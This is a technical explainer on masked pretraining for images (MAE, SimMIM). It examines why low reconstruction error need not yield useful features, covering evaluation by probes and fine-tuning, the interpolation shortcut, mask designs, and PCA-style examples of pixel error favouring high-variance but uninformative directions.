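# Why low reconstruction error in masked pretraining does not guarantee useful features

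## How masked reconstruction works and how its features are tested

Masked pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training program hides part of each input, such as some words of a sentence or some squares of a photograph, and the network learns to predict the hidden part from the rest. The predictions are mostly a by-product. Engineers want the network's *features*, the internal representation it builds during training, because they can reuse them for another job, such as classifying images, detecting objects or estimating depth. That later job is the *downstream task*, and *transfer* is how much the pretraining helps with it.

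The best-known version for images is the masked autoencoder (MAE), which He, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*. In *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a modified MAE on two billion web images. Their model matched or beat DINOv3, a leading model that learns without predicting pixels, on most of their depth-estimation and 3D-reconstruction benchmarks.

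### One training step

The network is a Vision Transformer (ViT), which treats an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens. It cuts a 224×224-pixel colour photograph into a 14×14 grid of 196 *patches*, each 16×16 pixels. With three colour channels, each patch is a list of 16×16×3 = 768 numbers. A linear layer converts each list into a token, and the network adds a position embedding, a second vector that marks the patch's place in the grid. Layers called attention blocks then pass information between the tokens.

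To mask an image, the program randomly shuffles its 196 tokens and discards the last 147. The share discarded, here 75%, is the *masking ratio*. Each pass through the data uses a new shuffle, so the same photograph yields a different problem.

The *encoder* receives only the 49 visible tokens. In ViT-Large, which He and colleagues used for most of their experiments, it has 24 blocks and works with vectors of 1,024 numbers. It outputs 49 feature vectors, one per visible patch, and each can carry information from the other 48 patches.

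The *decoder* reconstructs the whole grid, so its input has a *mask token* at each of the 147 masked positions. All mask tokens are copies of one learned vector and differ only in their position embeddings. The decoder has eight blocks and a width of 512, and it uses about 9% as much computation per token as the encoder. Its blocks pass information from the 49 encoded patches to the mask tokens, and a final linear layer converts the vector at each position into 768 predicted pixel values.

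The loss compares predictions with the truth on the hidden patches only:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{1}{768}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert_2^2$$

Here $M$ is the set of hidden patches (so $|M|=147$), $x_i$ holds the true pixel values of patch $i$, $\hat{x}_i$ holds the predicted values, and $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the encoder and decoder. This average squared difference is the *reconstruction error*. Each training step adjusts both $\theta$ and $\phi$ to lower it. He and colleagues also tried scoring all 196 patches, and accuracy on the later task dropped by about half a percentage point. They described the choice to leave out the visible patches as purely result-driven.

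A common variant changes the *target*, which is what the decoder must predict. It subtracts each patch's mean $\mu_i$ and divides by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, replacing $x_i$ with $\tilde{x}_i=(x_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$. The reconstruction error then depends only on the pattern within the patch, not on its overall brightness or contrast. With this change, the classification accuracy that He and colleagues measured after further training rose from 84.9% to 85.4%. *Masked Swingers* (Fuller, Lowe and colleagues, 2026) uses normalized pixels as the standard form of MAE.

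Once pretraining ends, the engineer discards the decoder and runs the encoder on complete images, all 196 patches at once.

Keeping mask tokens out of the encoder cuts the training computation by a factor of 3.3 and improves the features. When He and colleagues put the mask tokens into the encoder, the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on its frozen features fell from 73.5% to 59.6%. They attribute the drop to a mismatch between the encoder's input during pretraining, which is three quarters placeholders, and real images, which contain none.

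Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM*, took the other route in the same year. Their encoder processes the full grid, with a learned mask token standing in for each hidden patch, and they have no real decoder. One linear layer turns the encoder's output into pixels. The loss is the average absolute difference on the hidden pixels,

$$L=\frac{1}{\Omega(x_M)}\,\lVert y_M-x_M\rVert_1$$

where $x_M$ holds the true values, $y_M$ the predicted ones and $\Omega$ counts them. Squared error worked about as well (82.7% against 82.8% on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes). Scoring the visible pixels too cost them 1.1 points, a larger penalty than He and colleagues found. By default SimMIM hides 60% of the image in squares of 32×32 pixels. Such a square is the *masking unit*, the smallest block that the program hides or shows as a whole, and it can be larger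 than a patch. Because a single linear layer can do very little, nearly all the work of producing pixels falls on the encoder. In MAE the encoder and decoder share it.

### From denoising to masking

Even early autoencoders could reach low reconstruction error without learning useful features. An ordinary autoencoder maps its input to a hidden vector and back, and training minimizes the difference between input and output. If the hidden vector is large enough, the network can learn to copy its input. The error is then close to zero, but the features are no better than the raw input.

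In *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (2008), Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues set a random share of the input values to zero and trained the network to restore the original, so that copying the input no longer solved the problem. Kaiming He and colleagues credit the same group's follow-up, *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (2010), with presenting masking as one type of noise.

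Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) argued in *Context Encoders* that restoring scattered missing pixels takes little understanding of the image, because the damage is very local. They removed whole regions, up to a quarter of the picture, and trained a convolutional network to fill them in with a squared-error loss on the missing part. They then reused the encoder on PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labelled photographs. On classification, the context encoder scored 56.5%, slightly above a plain autoencoder, which learns to copy its input (53.8%), and a randomly initialized network (53.3%), but far below a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels (78.2%). On object detection, the plain autoencoder did worse than random initialization (41.9% against 43.4%). Pathak and colleagues were unsure whether learning good visual features requires generating pixels faithfully at all.

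Masked reconstruction first became popular in language. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) hid 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text and trained a transformer to predict them from the context on both sides. After further training on labelled examples, it set new records on eleven language tasks. BEiT (2021) applied the method to images by hiding patches and predicting a discrete code for each one, which it took from a separately trained network. The later MAE and SimMIM returned to predicting pixels.

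### Why images need a heavier mask than text

MAE masks 75% of an image's patches, whereas BERT masks 15% of a text's tokens and earlier work on masked images had used 20% to 50%. He et al. attribute the gap between MAE and BERT to information density. People produce language to communicate and pack it with meaning, so guessing even a few hidden words well takes some grasp of grammar and subject. A photograph is recorded light, and its neighbouring patches mostly continue one another, so a missing patch can often be recovered from the ones beside it without any idea of what the picture shows.

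"Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners", the paper that introduced MAE, argues that the decoder's design affects how abstract the encoder's features become. BERT needs only a trivial output network because it predicts words, which already carry meaning. MAE instead predicts pixel values, which are less abstract than anything a recognition task needs.

Xie and colleagues similarly stress that neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, so a network could do the task by copying nearby pixels. They also present the difference in redundancy between images and text as a hypothesis. Neither group measured the two on a common scale. The evidence is indirect, since it comes from the finding that masking ratios that suit text do not suit images at the usual patch size.

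Vincent and colleagues had used the redundancy of images to argue for the method, reasoning that it should let a network recover an image's stable structure from a partial view. Some redundancy is necessary to predict the hidden part, but too much makes the prediction trivial.

### How researchers test the features

Since pixel prediction is not the goal, researchers need another way to evaluate an encoder. The four most common tests differ in how much the tester may change the network before measuring its performance.

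The *nearest-neighbour test* (k-NN) involves no training. The tester runs the frozen encoder on every labelled training image and stores the features, then labels each new image by a vote among the stored images with the closest features. The usual recipe, about 20 neighbours with closer ones counting for more, comes from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO. A good score requires images of the same class to lie close together. Features that also vary a great deal with lighting or background lower the score, because that variation adds to the distance between images.

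A *linear probe* trains one linear layer on top of the frozen encoder. This test is less demanding than the nearest-neighbour test because the layer can give useful directions in the features a large weight and ignore the rest. It requires only that a weighted sum of the features be enough to read out the information. Since a ViT produces one vector per patch, many testers average the vectors before probing. Others use an *attentive probe*, which learns how much weight each patch should get. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) recommends attentive probing for masked models in particular, because their useful signal tends to stay spread over the patches.

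*Partial fine-tuning* unfreezes the last few blocks of the encoder and trains them with the classifier on the labelled task. This test can also detect information that the features encode nonlinearly, as long as a few trainable blocks can extract it.

*Full fine-tuning* trains every weight, so the pretrained features need not be useful as they are. The pretrained weights only have to be a better starting point than random ones. This is the most lenient of the four tests and takes the most compute, and it is the main yardstick in both the MAE and SimMIM papers. Xie and colleagues report linear-probe results but explicitly decline to judge their method by them.

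The choice of test matters because a probe and fine-tuning can rank the same two encoders in opposite orders. In *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) used 26 pretrained models and eleven datasets to check which test best predicts results elsewhere. Linear probing on ImageNet was the best general predictor of how the models ranked on other datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.85, and k-NN was nearly as good. Fine-tuning on only 10% of ImageNet's labels was a better predictor of how well a model would fine-tune on a new dataset. The comparison covered only classification tasks, so it provides little evidence about detection or depth.

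### What the loss measures and what the user wants

Pretraining searches for encoder parameters $\theta$ and decoder parameters $\phi$ that make $\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)$ small. The user then discards the decoder and wants a high $T(\theta)$, the encoder's accuracy on some downstream task under one of the four tests. $\mathcal{L}$ measures how well the two networks together predict hidden pixels from a quarter of the image, while $T$ measures the encoder alone, usually on labels, with the whole image available. Training never computes $T$, so any link between the two quantities must come from what the networks have to learn to predict the pixels.

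Two encoders can have the same reconstruction loss even if one has less useful features. Suppose a reversible function $h$ scrambles an encoder's features. If the decoder first undoes $h$, its predictions and loss stay exactly the same, but a nearest-neighbour test on the scrambled features could give far worse results. Real decoders are too small to undo every possible $h$, but they can still undo some.

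How the encoder and decoder divide the work of reconstruction is also unsettled. Yang and colleagues found that the best general-purpose features in a 32-block MAE encoder appear as early as the 20th block. They conjecture that the small decoder cannot reconstruct pixels on its own, so the encoder's last blocks do part of its job. If so, some of the processing that lowers the reconstruction loss also makes the encoder's final output less useful.

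An encoder with low reconstruction error may still learn useful features. Deciding that it has failed to transfer requires a comparison, and three are used in the literature.

The first comparison is with the same architecture trained from scratch on the same labelled data, starting from random weights. If the pretrained encoder does no better, pretraining has not helped. The comparison is fair only if the scratch run is well tuned. Large ViTs are hard to train on ImageNet alone, and He and colleagues needed a carefully regularized recipe to reach 82.5% accuracy with ViT-Large, against 84.9% after MAE pretraining with their default settings.

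Comparing MAE with another pretraining method sets a tougher standard. MoCo v3 trains an encoder to give matching features to two altered copies of the same image. After full fine-tuning, it reached 84.1% with ViT-Large, while a longer-trained MAE with normalized pixels reached 85.9%. MoCo v3 did better under a linear probe, with 77.6% against 75.8% for MAE, so anyone who says MAE's features fail has to say on which test. For a closer comparison, Fuller and colleagues altered MAE so that two views of an image swap their summary vectors before decoding, and held the architecture and total computation fixed. After 800 passes through the data, one variant matched MAE on full fine-tuning (83.1% against 83.0%) and fell slightly behind on the linear probe, but beat it by 4.2 points on the nearest-neighbour test.

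The last comparison changes only the mask. It is the most informative one for the link between reconstruction and transfer, because the architecture, data and target stay fixed while the prediction problem changes. It also catches failures that the scratch baseline misses. When He and colleagues hid 75% of the image in large blocks instead of scattered patches, fine-tuned accuracy was 82.8%, which is 0.3 points above training from scratch but 2.1 points below the same method with a random mask. On the linear probe, the gap between the two masks was 9.6 points.

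## Filling in hidden patches by interpolation

When a mask leaves visible pixels close to every hidden one, a network can lower its reconstruction error by continuing colours and lines across the gap, without representing what the image shows. This is the *interpolation shortcut*. Yang and colleagues cite it as a reason for changing MAE's mask. They argue that if the mask hides single patches, a model can produce a plausible picture by copying from the visible patches beside each hidden one.

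Whether trained networks do this is harder to establish than it sounds, partly because researchers use the word "interpolation" for three different operations.

### Three operations under one name

Copying and smoothing predict a hidden pixel from nearby visible ones, either by taking the value of one or by averaging several with weights that depend only on distance. *NeighborMAE* (2026), a method for pretraining on Earth-observation images, has to guard against direct copying between images. The network receives two overlapping images of the ground, both partly hidden, so a pixel hidden in one image may be visible at the same spot in the other. If the ground has not changed in between, the network can copy the value across. The method therefore calculates the error that copying would produce at each such pixel and caps the pixel's loss at that value, so unchanged ground adds almost nothing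 to the loss. It also hides more of the images when they overlap more.

Feature averaging works on the vectors inside the network. In an attention block, each token $i$ receives a weighted average of vectors $v_j$ computed from the other tokens:

$$z_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}$$

The vectors $q_i$ and $k_j$, of length $d$, also come from the tokens through learned matrices. The weights in each row are positive and sum to 1. Cao, Xu and Clifton (2022) analysed MAE's decoder this way in *How to Understand Masked Autoencoders*. They show that the shared mask token contributes almost nothing, since one can drop the hidden positions from the sum and adjust the remaining weights with an error that shrinks as the number of patches grows. This leaves, for each hidden patch, a weighted sum of the features of visible patches,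 $v_i=\sum_{j\in\mathcal N}a_jv_j$, where $\mathcal N$ is the set of visible patches. They call this a global interpolation and conclude that MAE does not infer a hidden patch merely from its adjacent neighbours.

That answer goes further than the equation supports. The sum runs over all visible patches, but the weights can still be concentrated on the two or three nearest ones. The theorem that Cao and colleagues use to extend the result to the later decoder layers even assumes that attention weights fall off exponentially with distance. A transformer moves any kind of information into a hidden position by averaging features. This amounts to smoothing if the weights sit on neighbouring patches, but not if the token for a hidden eye draws on the visible eye on the other side of the face.

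A network can also fill in hidden patches by inference from content, representing what the picture shows and using that to work out what belongs in the hole. As evidence, He and colleagues took an MAE trained with 75% of each image hidden and gave it images with even more hidden. Its completions differed from the originals but were plausible as objects and scenes, and they argue that extending lines or textures could not have produced them. They hypothesize that this behaviour is linked to learning useful features. Yang and colleagues show similar cases where the neighbouring pixels do not contain the missing content, including a person whom the model fills in from a reflection and a red area that it restores from the symmetry of a pattern. These examples show that a network can infer from content, but they are too few to establish how much of the drop in average loss comes from doing so.

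### A gap in a row of pixels

A one-dimensional example shows how well copying and smoothing alone can reconstruct hidden pixels. It uses a long row of grey pixels, each with mean 0 and variance 1, in which two pixels at distance $r$ have correlation $\rho^{r}$, with $\rho=0.95$. Adjacent pixels then correlate at 0.95 and pixels ten apart at about 0.60.

The mask hides a run of $w$ pixels and leaves the rest of the row visible. The last visible pixel before the gap is $x_0$ and the first one after it is $x_L$, where $L=w+1$. A hidden pixel $x_k$ is at distance $a=k$ from $x_0$ and $b=L-k$ from $x_L$.

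Suppose the prediction is $\hat x_k=\alpha x_0+\beta x_L$. Its average squared error is smallest when the leftover $x_k-\hat x_k$ is uncorrelated with both visible pixels, which gives two equations:

$$\alpha+\beta\rho^{L}=\rho^{a},\qquad \alpha\rho^{L}+\beta=\rho^{b}$$

Their solution is

$$\alpha=\frac{\rho^{a}(1-\rho^{2b})}{1-\rho^{2L}},\qquad \beta=\frac{\rho^{b}(1-\rho^{2a})}{1-\rho^{2L}}$$

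and the error that remains is $1-\alpha\rho^a-\beta\rho^b$, which simplifies to

$$e_k=\frac{(1-\rho^{2a})(1-\rho^{2b})}{1-\rho^{2L}}$$

No weighted sum of visible pixels is more accurate than this two-pixel prediction. A pixel $c$ steps to the left of $x_0$ has the same correlations with $x_k$, $x_0$ and $x_L$ as $x_0$ has, all multiplied by $\rho^{c}$. The error of the two-pixel prediction is uncorrelated with $x_0$, so it is uncorrelated with that pixel too, and the same holds on the right. If the pixel values are jointly Gaussian, no function of the visible pixels can do better, however large the network.

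The table gives the error averaged over the gap. For comparison, it includes the error from copying the nearest visible pixel, which is $2(1-\rho^{r})$ at distance $r$, and the error from always guessing the mean.

| Hidden pixels in a row | Best prediction | Copying the nearest visible pixel | Guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

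With four pixels hidden, the weights for the leftmost one are 0.80 and 0.20, almost exactly those given by linear interpolation between the two visible pixels. Even with 16 pixels hidden, the width of a standard patch, the two edge pixels account for 71% of the variance.

The formula does not depend on what the row depicts. Its only constant is $\rho$, which a network can learn from any collection of smooth images. An encoder that outputs the raw pixels as its features, paired with a decoder that computes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, reaches the lowest possible error here.

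Recognizing the content of a real photograph helps to fill holes, but it can only remove error that interpolation leaves behind. If real images behaved like this row, recognition could remove at most 0.05 of the variance for single hidden pixels and at most 0.29 for runs of 16, so the incentive to learn content grows with the size of the gap. The row is only a rough model of an image. A hidden patch can have visible pixels on four sides, which makes it easier to fill, but the outlines of objects break the smooth correlation and make it harder.

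### The linear masked autoencoder

The same pull toward the edges of the gap appears when the features themselves are learned, at least in a model simple enough to solve on paper. Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, studied an MAE whose encoder and decoder are single matrices. Let $X$ hold $n$ images of $d$ pixels each. The encoder $A$ compresses the $d$ pixels to $k$ numbers and the decoder $B$ expands them again. A random mask $R$ of zeros and ones hides each patch of $p$ pixels with probability $m$. The loss is

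$$\ell_m(A,B)=\mathbb E_R\,\lVert X-(R\odot X)AB\rVert^2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Unlike the real MAE, this version scores the visible patches along with the hidden ones.

Averaging over masks takes two facts. A pixel is visible with probability $1-m$, so the average masked image is $(1-m)X$. Two pixels in the same patch are visible together with probability $1-m$, whereas two pixels in different patches are visible together only with probability $(1-m)^2$. Substituting these gives

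$$\ell_m(A,B)=\lVert X-(1-m)XAB\rVert^2+m(1-m)\lVert GAB\rVert^2,\qquad G^\top G=\mathrm{blkdiag}_p(X^\top X)$$

The block-diagonal matrix keeps the products between pixels of the same patch and sets all others to zero.

The first term is close to an ordinary reconstruction error. The second is a sum over patches, $\lVert GAB\rVert^2=\sum_P\lVert X_P(AB)_P\rVert^2$, where $X_P$ holds the pixels of patch $P$ and $(AB)_P$ the weights that act on them. Each summand measures the size of one patch's contribution to the output. A prediction that relies heavily on one patch changes a lot depending on whether that patch is visible, and the second term penalizes this variation. The way to predict well with the smallest penalty is to spread the reliance over several patches, which requires information that those patches share.

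Bisulco and colleagues also derive the best decoder, which spans the top $k$ eigenvectors of $X^\top X\,V^{-1}X^\top X$, where $V=(1-m)X^\top X+m\,\mathrm{blkdiag}_p(X^\top X)$. When $m=0$, this reduces to an ordinary autoencoder, which is equivalent to principal component analysis. The same reduction holds at any masking ratio if pixels correlate only within their own patch. In this model, masking therefore changes the solution only through correlations between patches.

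To see which correlations the encoder picks up, they used data from an Ising model, a standard model of magnets in physics. Each sample is a ring of 32 values, each $+1$ or $-1$, in which neighbours tend to agree with strength $J = 2$. They approximated the correlation between two values at distance $r$ by $\tanh(J)^r$, or about $0.964^r$, the same form as for the row of pixels above. They cut the ring into four patches of eight, set $m$ to 0.5 and compressed the 32 values to six features.

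Without masking, the encoder's features were waves of different frequencies spread over the whole ring. With masking, the encoder put its largest weights on the values at the patch boundaries, which correlate most strongly with the neighbouring patches and are therefore the most useful for filling them in. The encoder had learned the linear version of the formula for the row, which fills a gap using the pixels at its edge.

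Bisulco and colleagues argue that a masked autoencoder selects features that are present redundantly in several patches, whereas an unmasked one selects whatever explains the most variance. They suggest that masking may work because many perception tasks also depend on redundant information. This is plausible for photographs, where the parts of a dog are all evidence of the same dog. In the Ising ring, however, the redundancy comes only from adjacency, and masking drove the encoder toward it just as readily.

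Scoring only the hidden values, as the real MAE does, does not remove the ambiguity. Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, analysed a linear autoencoder with a single feature under that rule. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the data and $u$ the direction of the feature. The part of the loss that pulls the feature toward $u$ is proportional to $u^\top\Sigma u$ without masking and to $u^\top(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)u$ with masking. Removing the diagonal leaves only the correlations between different values. They prove that, under suitable noise, the masked version finds a useful hidden direction that the unmasked version misses.

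Their data, though, contain one shared signal plus independent noise at every position, so every correlation between positions comes from the signal. In photographs, the strongest correlations are between adjacent pixels. When individual values are masked, a model can no longer lower its reconstruction error by copying a pixel onto itself, but it can still do so by copying a neighbouring pixel.

### Random, block and grid masks

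He and colleagues ran the most direct experiment on masks that make interpolation easier or harder. They pretrained ViT-Large on ImageNet for 800 passes through the data and compared the usual random masking with block masking, which removes large contiguous regions, and grid masking, which keeps one patch in every four at regular intervals.

| Mask | Share hidden | Training loss compared with random | Reconstructions compared with random | Fine-tuned accuracy | Linear probe |
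|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75% | | | 84.9% | 73.5% |
| Grid | 75% | lower | sharper | 84.0% | 66.0% |
| Block | 75% | higher | blurrier | 82.8% | 63.9% |
| Block | 50% | not stated | not stated | 83.9% | 72.3% |

The grid mask gave better reconstructions than the random mask but worse features. Accuracy was 0.9 points lower with fine-tuning and 7.5 points lower with a linear probe, although both masks hide 147 of the 196 patches.

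The geometry of the grid mask fits the interpolation account. The grid keeps every second patch in every second row, so a hidden patch away from the image's border has visible patches on two opposite sides or at all four corners. Under random masking, about 9% of interior hidden patches have no visible patch among their eight neighbours, and the network must fill those in from patches further away. The average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one (AvgDist) is one way to measure this difference.

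A harder prediction task does not always produce better features. At 75% masking, the block mask had the highest loss of the three masks and also the worst features. The grid mask had the lowest loss, but its features were less accurate than the random mask's. Lower loss therefore accompanied better features when the mask changed from block to random, but worse features when it changed from random to grid. Part of the reason is that each mask sets a different prediction problem, so the three losses are not directly comparable.

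It is also uncertain whether the grid model's features are worse because it interpolated. He and colleagues did not examine how the model filled the gaps, and the grid mask differs from the random one in other ways. An encoder trained on the grid never receives two adjacent patches together, yet at test time it receives all 196. A regular grid also allows at most four distinct masks, even if its starting point can shift.

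The number of distinct masks also matters. Medina Moreira and colleagues compared giving each image one fixed random mask with drawing a new one at every pass. Without random cropping and flipping, new masks led to better accuracy on the later task, both for a convolutional autoencoder on CIFAR-10 (a set of 32×32 photographs) and for ViT-Base on a 100-class part of ImageNet. In the ViT experiments, restoring cropping and flipping closed much of the gap. He and colleagues used random cropping, so lack of mask variety probably explains only part of the grid's shortfall. None of their experiments separates the three explanations.

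### Looking inside trained networks

A more direct test checks which visible pixels a trained network's predictions depend on. The *Jacobian* of a reconstruction contains the derivative of each predicted pixel with respect to each input pixel, which measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in that input. If the network is smoothing, the large derivatives for a hidden pixel should be those with respect to the visible pixels closest to it.

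For the linear model, the Jacobian is the matrix $AB$. Bisulco and colleagues trained linear networks on CIFAR-10 and averaged the size of the Jacobian's entries at each distance between input and output pixels. An ordinary autoencoder's output depended mostly on the closest pixels, and that of a denoising autoencoder, which had to remove random noise, depended on a slightly wider area. The MAE, with 80% of the image hidden in 2×2 patches, had to use pixels much further away because the patch containing the output pixel was usually hidden.

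They then trained an MAE built from ViT blocks at the same settings and mapped the Jacobian for selected output pixels at several points in training. Early on, each predicted pixel depended on a tight cluster of pixels around it. The cluster gradually spread, and by the end of training it included distant parts of the image. They found the same progression on ImageNet images at 64×64 resolution.

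The final maps also differed from image to image. In a photograph of a horse and a person, the prediction for one pixel depended partly on the person's shirt, while predictions for background pixels depended on similar-looking background. The formula for the row of pixels cannot produce such differences because its weights depend only on distance, so these networks were doing more than smoothing by the end of training.

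It is hard to say how much more, because the maps cover only a few output pixels in a few images. They also describe the response to small changes, while masking removes whole patches, and Bisulco and colleagues use the technique as a heuristic. A broad Jacobian also does not show that the network has learned what the image contains. A network that fills a patch of sky with the average colour of all visible sky has a broad Jacobian but may not encode that the patch is sky.

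Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, argue that the shortcut arises at the edges of the hidden region. They model an image as generated by a hierarchy of hidden causes, with objects and shapes near the top and textures near the bottom. They prove that, for each mask and under their assumptions, an MAE recovers the smallest set of causes that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share. When the hidden region is small, this set includes low-level causes such as texture.

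Kong and colleagues argue that the model fills in hidden pixels near the visible region by interpolating from neighboring visible pixels, and so captures low-level information. They suggest leaving these border pixels out of the loss when the later task needs high-level features. In the row of pixels, interpolating across a gap of 16 leaves an error of about 0.10 at the outermost hidden pixels and about 0.41 at the middle ones, so there is far more error left to reduce in the middle. The claim about borders comes from their theory, and they don't report an experiment on the proposed change to the loss.

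*Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders* (Fu, Lian and colleagues, 2024) measured attention in the decoder, where a mask token can draw on both the visible patches and the other mask tokens. Averaged over ImageNet's validation images, attention from mask tokens to visible tokens was 1.42, against 0.39 from mask tokens to one another, although one might expect neighbouring hidden patches to need each other to produce a coherent picture.

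In CrossMAE, mask tokens cannot attend to each other, so the decoder fills in each hidden patch independently. Its reconstructions were still coherent. After 800 epochs of pretraining and fine-tuning on ImageNet, CrossMAE reached 83.7% accuracy with ViT-Base, against 83.3% for MAE, and the two tied at 85.4% with ViT-Large. On the COCO object detection benchmark, CrossMAE was ahead by 0.9 points with ViT-Base and 0.3 with ViT-Large. Restoring attention between mask tokens did not help.

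On its own, cutting that attention lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 82.9% in a step-by-step comparison over 400 passes. Most of the improvement came with two further changes: predicting only a third of the hidden patches, and letting each decoder block draw on several encoder blocks instead of only the last. The early decoder blocks then drew mainly on late encoder blocks, while the late decoder blocks, where most of the fine detail emerges, drew on early encoder blocks.

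Fu and colleagues show that the visible tokens already contain everything needed to fill a hidden patch. They conclude that the encoder learns a global representation of the image, which the decoder only reads out, but their results do not show that this information is global. Interpolation also fills each hidden pixel independently. In the row of pixels, every prediction uses the same two visible values and ignores the other predictions, yet together they form a smooth line. Both a rich representation of the scene and smoothing would be expected to produce coherent predictions without exchange between hidden patches.

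*Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) takes the opposite view from Fu and Cao. It starts from the fact that a hidden patch has the same true pixels under every mask. Reconstructions of that patch from different visible sets are therefore pulled toward the same value, and so toward each other. On this reading, MAE's objective mainly aligns local features, patch by patch. This is compatible with the wide Jacobians, since the network may need information from distant patches to reconstruct a patch consistently.

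### Interpolation as a stage and as a useful skill

The widening Jacobians suggest a defence of masked pretraining. A network may learn to interpolate first, because nearby pixels are the easiest source of information, and move beyond it with longer training. The accuracy curves fit this explanation. In experiments by He and colleagues, the linear-probe accuracy of ViT-Large was still rising at 1,600 passes through the data, and Bisulco and colleagues saw it rise past 1,500 on CIFAR-10, especially for larger models. The connection is a conjecture, because the Jacobian maps and the accuracy curves come from separate analyses.

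Even if it holds, the mask limits how much the network can gain by learning more than interpolation. In the row of pixels, longer training would change nothing, because the two edge pixels already give the best possible prediction. Images are more complex, but when every hidden patch touches a visible one, interpolation leaves less error to reduce by learning content. He and colleagues trained their grid model for the same 800 passes as the random one, and it scored 7.5 points lower on the linear probe. A much longer run with the grid mask would show whether the network eventually moves beyond the shortcut.

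A different defence is that some tasks depend on local detail, such as exactly how brightness changes across a patch, though image classification may gain little from it. Bisulco and colleagues trained linear MAEs on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, shrunk to 32×32 pixels, and used the features to predict the distance to each part of the scene. When the number of features was small, masked models of every patch size they tried beat the unmasked autoencoder. Masking helped even though a linear model captures only correlations between pairs of pixels and so cannot recognize a car.

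Yang and colleagues' results support a similar point at full scale. On NYUv2, a set of indoor scenes with measured depth, they froze each encoder and trained a small network on top to predict distance. Their pixel-trained encoder had an error of 0.268, against 0.320 for DINOv3 and 0.465 for the original MAE. They attribute its strength on such tasks to the low-level detail that pixel prediction preserves.

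This supports keeping pixel-level information, but not the shortcut of copying from neighbouring patches. Yang and colleagues hid the images in blocks of 4×4 patches to make such copying harder, and they also enlarged the decoder and the training set. The original MAE, which hides patches individually, was the weakest of the encoders they compared on that test.

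## Why pixel error can reward uninformative features

A mask that leaves no visible patch near a hidden one can make interpolation less useful, but squared pixel error still weights each property of an image by how much that property changes the pixel values. The properties that identify an object often change those values very little.

In a 224×224 colour photograph of a bird with pixel values between 0 and 1, brightening the whole picture by 0.1 changes 150,528 numbers and adds about 1,505 to the summed squared difference. Changing every value in one 16×16 patch by 0.5 adds 192. That patch may contain the bird's head, which matters far more for classification than the overall brightness, but getting the brightness right lowers the error about eight times as much.

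### Reconstruction without a mask

A linear autoencoder without a mask shows this weighting exactly, because it is equivalent to *principal component analysis* (PCA). PCA finds the directions in pixel space along which a set of images varies most and orders them by variance.

Let $x$ be an image with the average image subtracted, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the pixels, and $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots\ge\lambda_d$ its eigenvalues. A linear encoder turns $x$ into $K$ numbers and a linear decoder turns them back into an image. Every output then lies in some $K$-dimensional subspace, and the closest point to $x$ in that subspace is its orthogonal projection $Px$. The average error is

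$$\mathbb E\lVert x-Px\rVert^2=\operatorname{tr}\Sigma-\operatorname{tr}(P\Sigma)$$

The first term is the total variance of the data, which doesn't depend on the network. The second is the variance inside the subspace, which reaches its maximum of $\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_K$ when the subspace is spanned by the first $K$ principal components. The best linear autoencoder therefore keeps the $K$ directions of highest variance, whatever they represent.

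Three coordinates are enough to make this go wrong. Suppose $x_1=s+n_1$ and $x_2=s+n_2$, where $s$ is a signal of variance 1 that both coordinates share and $n_1$, $n_2$ are independent noise of variance 0.2. The third coordinate $x_3$ is independent noise of variance 9. Then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.2&1&0\\1&1.2&0\\0&0&9\end{pmatrix}$$

and the total variance is 11.4. The eigenvalues are 9 for the third coordinate, 2.2 for the shared direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ and 0.2 for the difference between the first two. An autoencoder with a single feature keeps the third coordinate, which leaves an error of 2.4. Keeping the shared direction would leave 9.2. The network with the lower error has discarded the signal completely.

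### Where the label information lies

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argue that real images do resemble this example. They claim that reconstruction is ill-conditioned, ill-posed and misaligned with perception.

One experiment used PCA to filter images before classification. It projected every training and test image onto either the top or the bottom principal components of the dataset, then trained a small convolutional classifier, ResNet9, on the filtered images. On TinyImagenet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs, the classifier reached 45% test accuracy with the top components, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which hold only 20%. The shares add up to 110% because the two sets of components overlap.

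The bottom components performed better at other cut-offs and on other datasets, with and without data augmentation, except on datasets whose images have no background.

These results should be interpreted with the size of each set in mind. Natural 64×64 colour images have 12,288 principal components, and the variance falls steeply from one to the next. A common model makes the variance of component $k$ proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a$ typically between 1.6 and 2.0. At $a=1.6$, the first 26 components hold 90% of the variance, and all the components after the eighth together hold the bottom 20%. On this rough model, the experiment compares a few dozen components with more than 12,000.

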